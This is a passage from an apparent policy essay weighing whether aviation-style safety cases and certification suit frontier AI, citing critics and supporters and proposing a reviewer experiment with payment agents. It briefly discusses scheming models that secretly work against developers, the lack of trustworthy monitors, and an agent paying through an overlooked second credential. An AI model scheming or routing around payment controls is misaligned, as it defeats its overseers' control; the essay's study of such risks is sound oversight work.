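Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Amodei therefore argues that AI regulation should follow the model of agencies like the FAA. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. That power would bring frontier AI closer to certification than present laws do.

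*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks measurable limits like aviation's 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. With such a limit, developers would at least have to state what they consider acceptable. But testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, and for trained networks, developers cannot yet provide the evidence of correctness that aviation relies on instead.

Grosvenor and colleagues find that guidance and research in nuclear power, aviation and space converge on five requirements: a validated reference that makes the final decision, an independent check on every consequential action, a way to handle unfamiliar inputs, a human override and a documented life cycle. They acknowledge that their sources range from a proposed rule to research papers, but the agreement across separate fields is still encouraging.

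The best argument for applying these standards to frontier AI is that they give developers a reason to check the assumptions that safety depends on, even without failure rates or an understanding of how the model works. In both the Cambrian Coast incident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, reviewers did not see everything that safety depended on. A frontier developer could easily make the same mistake by overlooking a second payment credential. If it had to write down the assumption that only one credential exists, name the person responsible and show the evidence to an outsider, somebody would have a reason to look for another. Feakins and colleagues add that developers' evaluations and published reports on their models already provide much of the raw material for a hazard log.

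### The case that they would give false comfort

Leveson objects to safety cases because of both confirmation bias and the difficulty of reviewing them. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) doubts that regulators could find enough people able to judge any argument an applicant might make. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, and the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry were too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted applicants' probability calculations. He could not explain how they would know whether the calculations were right.

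This problem could be worse for frontier AI, where even the developers do not fully understand the models and much of the evidence is confidential. Leveson also reported that some companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape stricter procedures. She prefers prescriptive rules based on precedent, as in civil aviation. Frontier AI has few precedents, but a regulator could already write such rules for a payment gateway, requiring that it block by default, that the credentials stay out of the agent's reach, and that the log be compared with the bank statement every day.

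Supporters of safety cases concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but reject some other objections because they rest on false premises. Hobbs reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave, whose review condemned the Nimrod safety case, as saying that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

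The most serious objection is that these standards were developed for accidents, whereas some of the feared harms from AI involve an adversary. A worn wheel can cause a wrong speed reading, but an adversary may search for conditions that the safety rules don't cover. Greenblatt argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* that it will be hard to use known methods to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. A certificate for the payment gateway could be entirely correct without showing whether the agent is scheming. Customers who treated it as a certificate for the agent might give the agent access to their email, code and customer records because its payments were safe.

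This is a strong reason to keep a certificate's scope narrow, but a weaker reason to reject the standards altogether. Security engineers already design for adversaries, and the gateway's proof covers a hostile agent if the agent has no other way to pay. The supporters' case is weakest for claims such as "this model has no hidden aims", because nobody can yet write the specification or provide a trustworthy monitor.

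An experiment could test whether safety cases give reviewers false confidence. Researchers could set up 20 payment agents and hide a second credential in ten of them. Some reviewers would judge each agent from a written safety case, and others would spend the same time inspecting it. If those who read the safety case approved more of the faulty agents, regulators would have good reason to fund inspectors instead.
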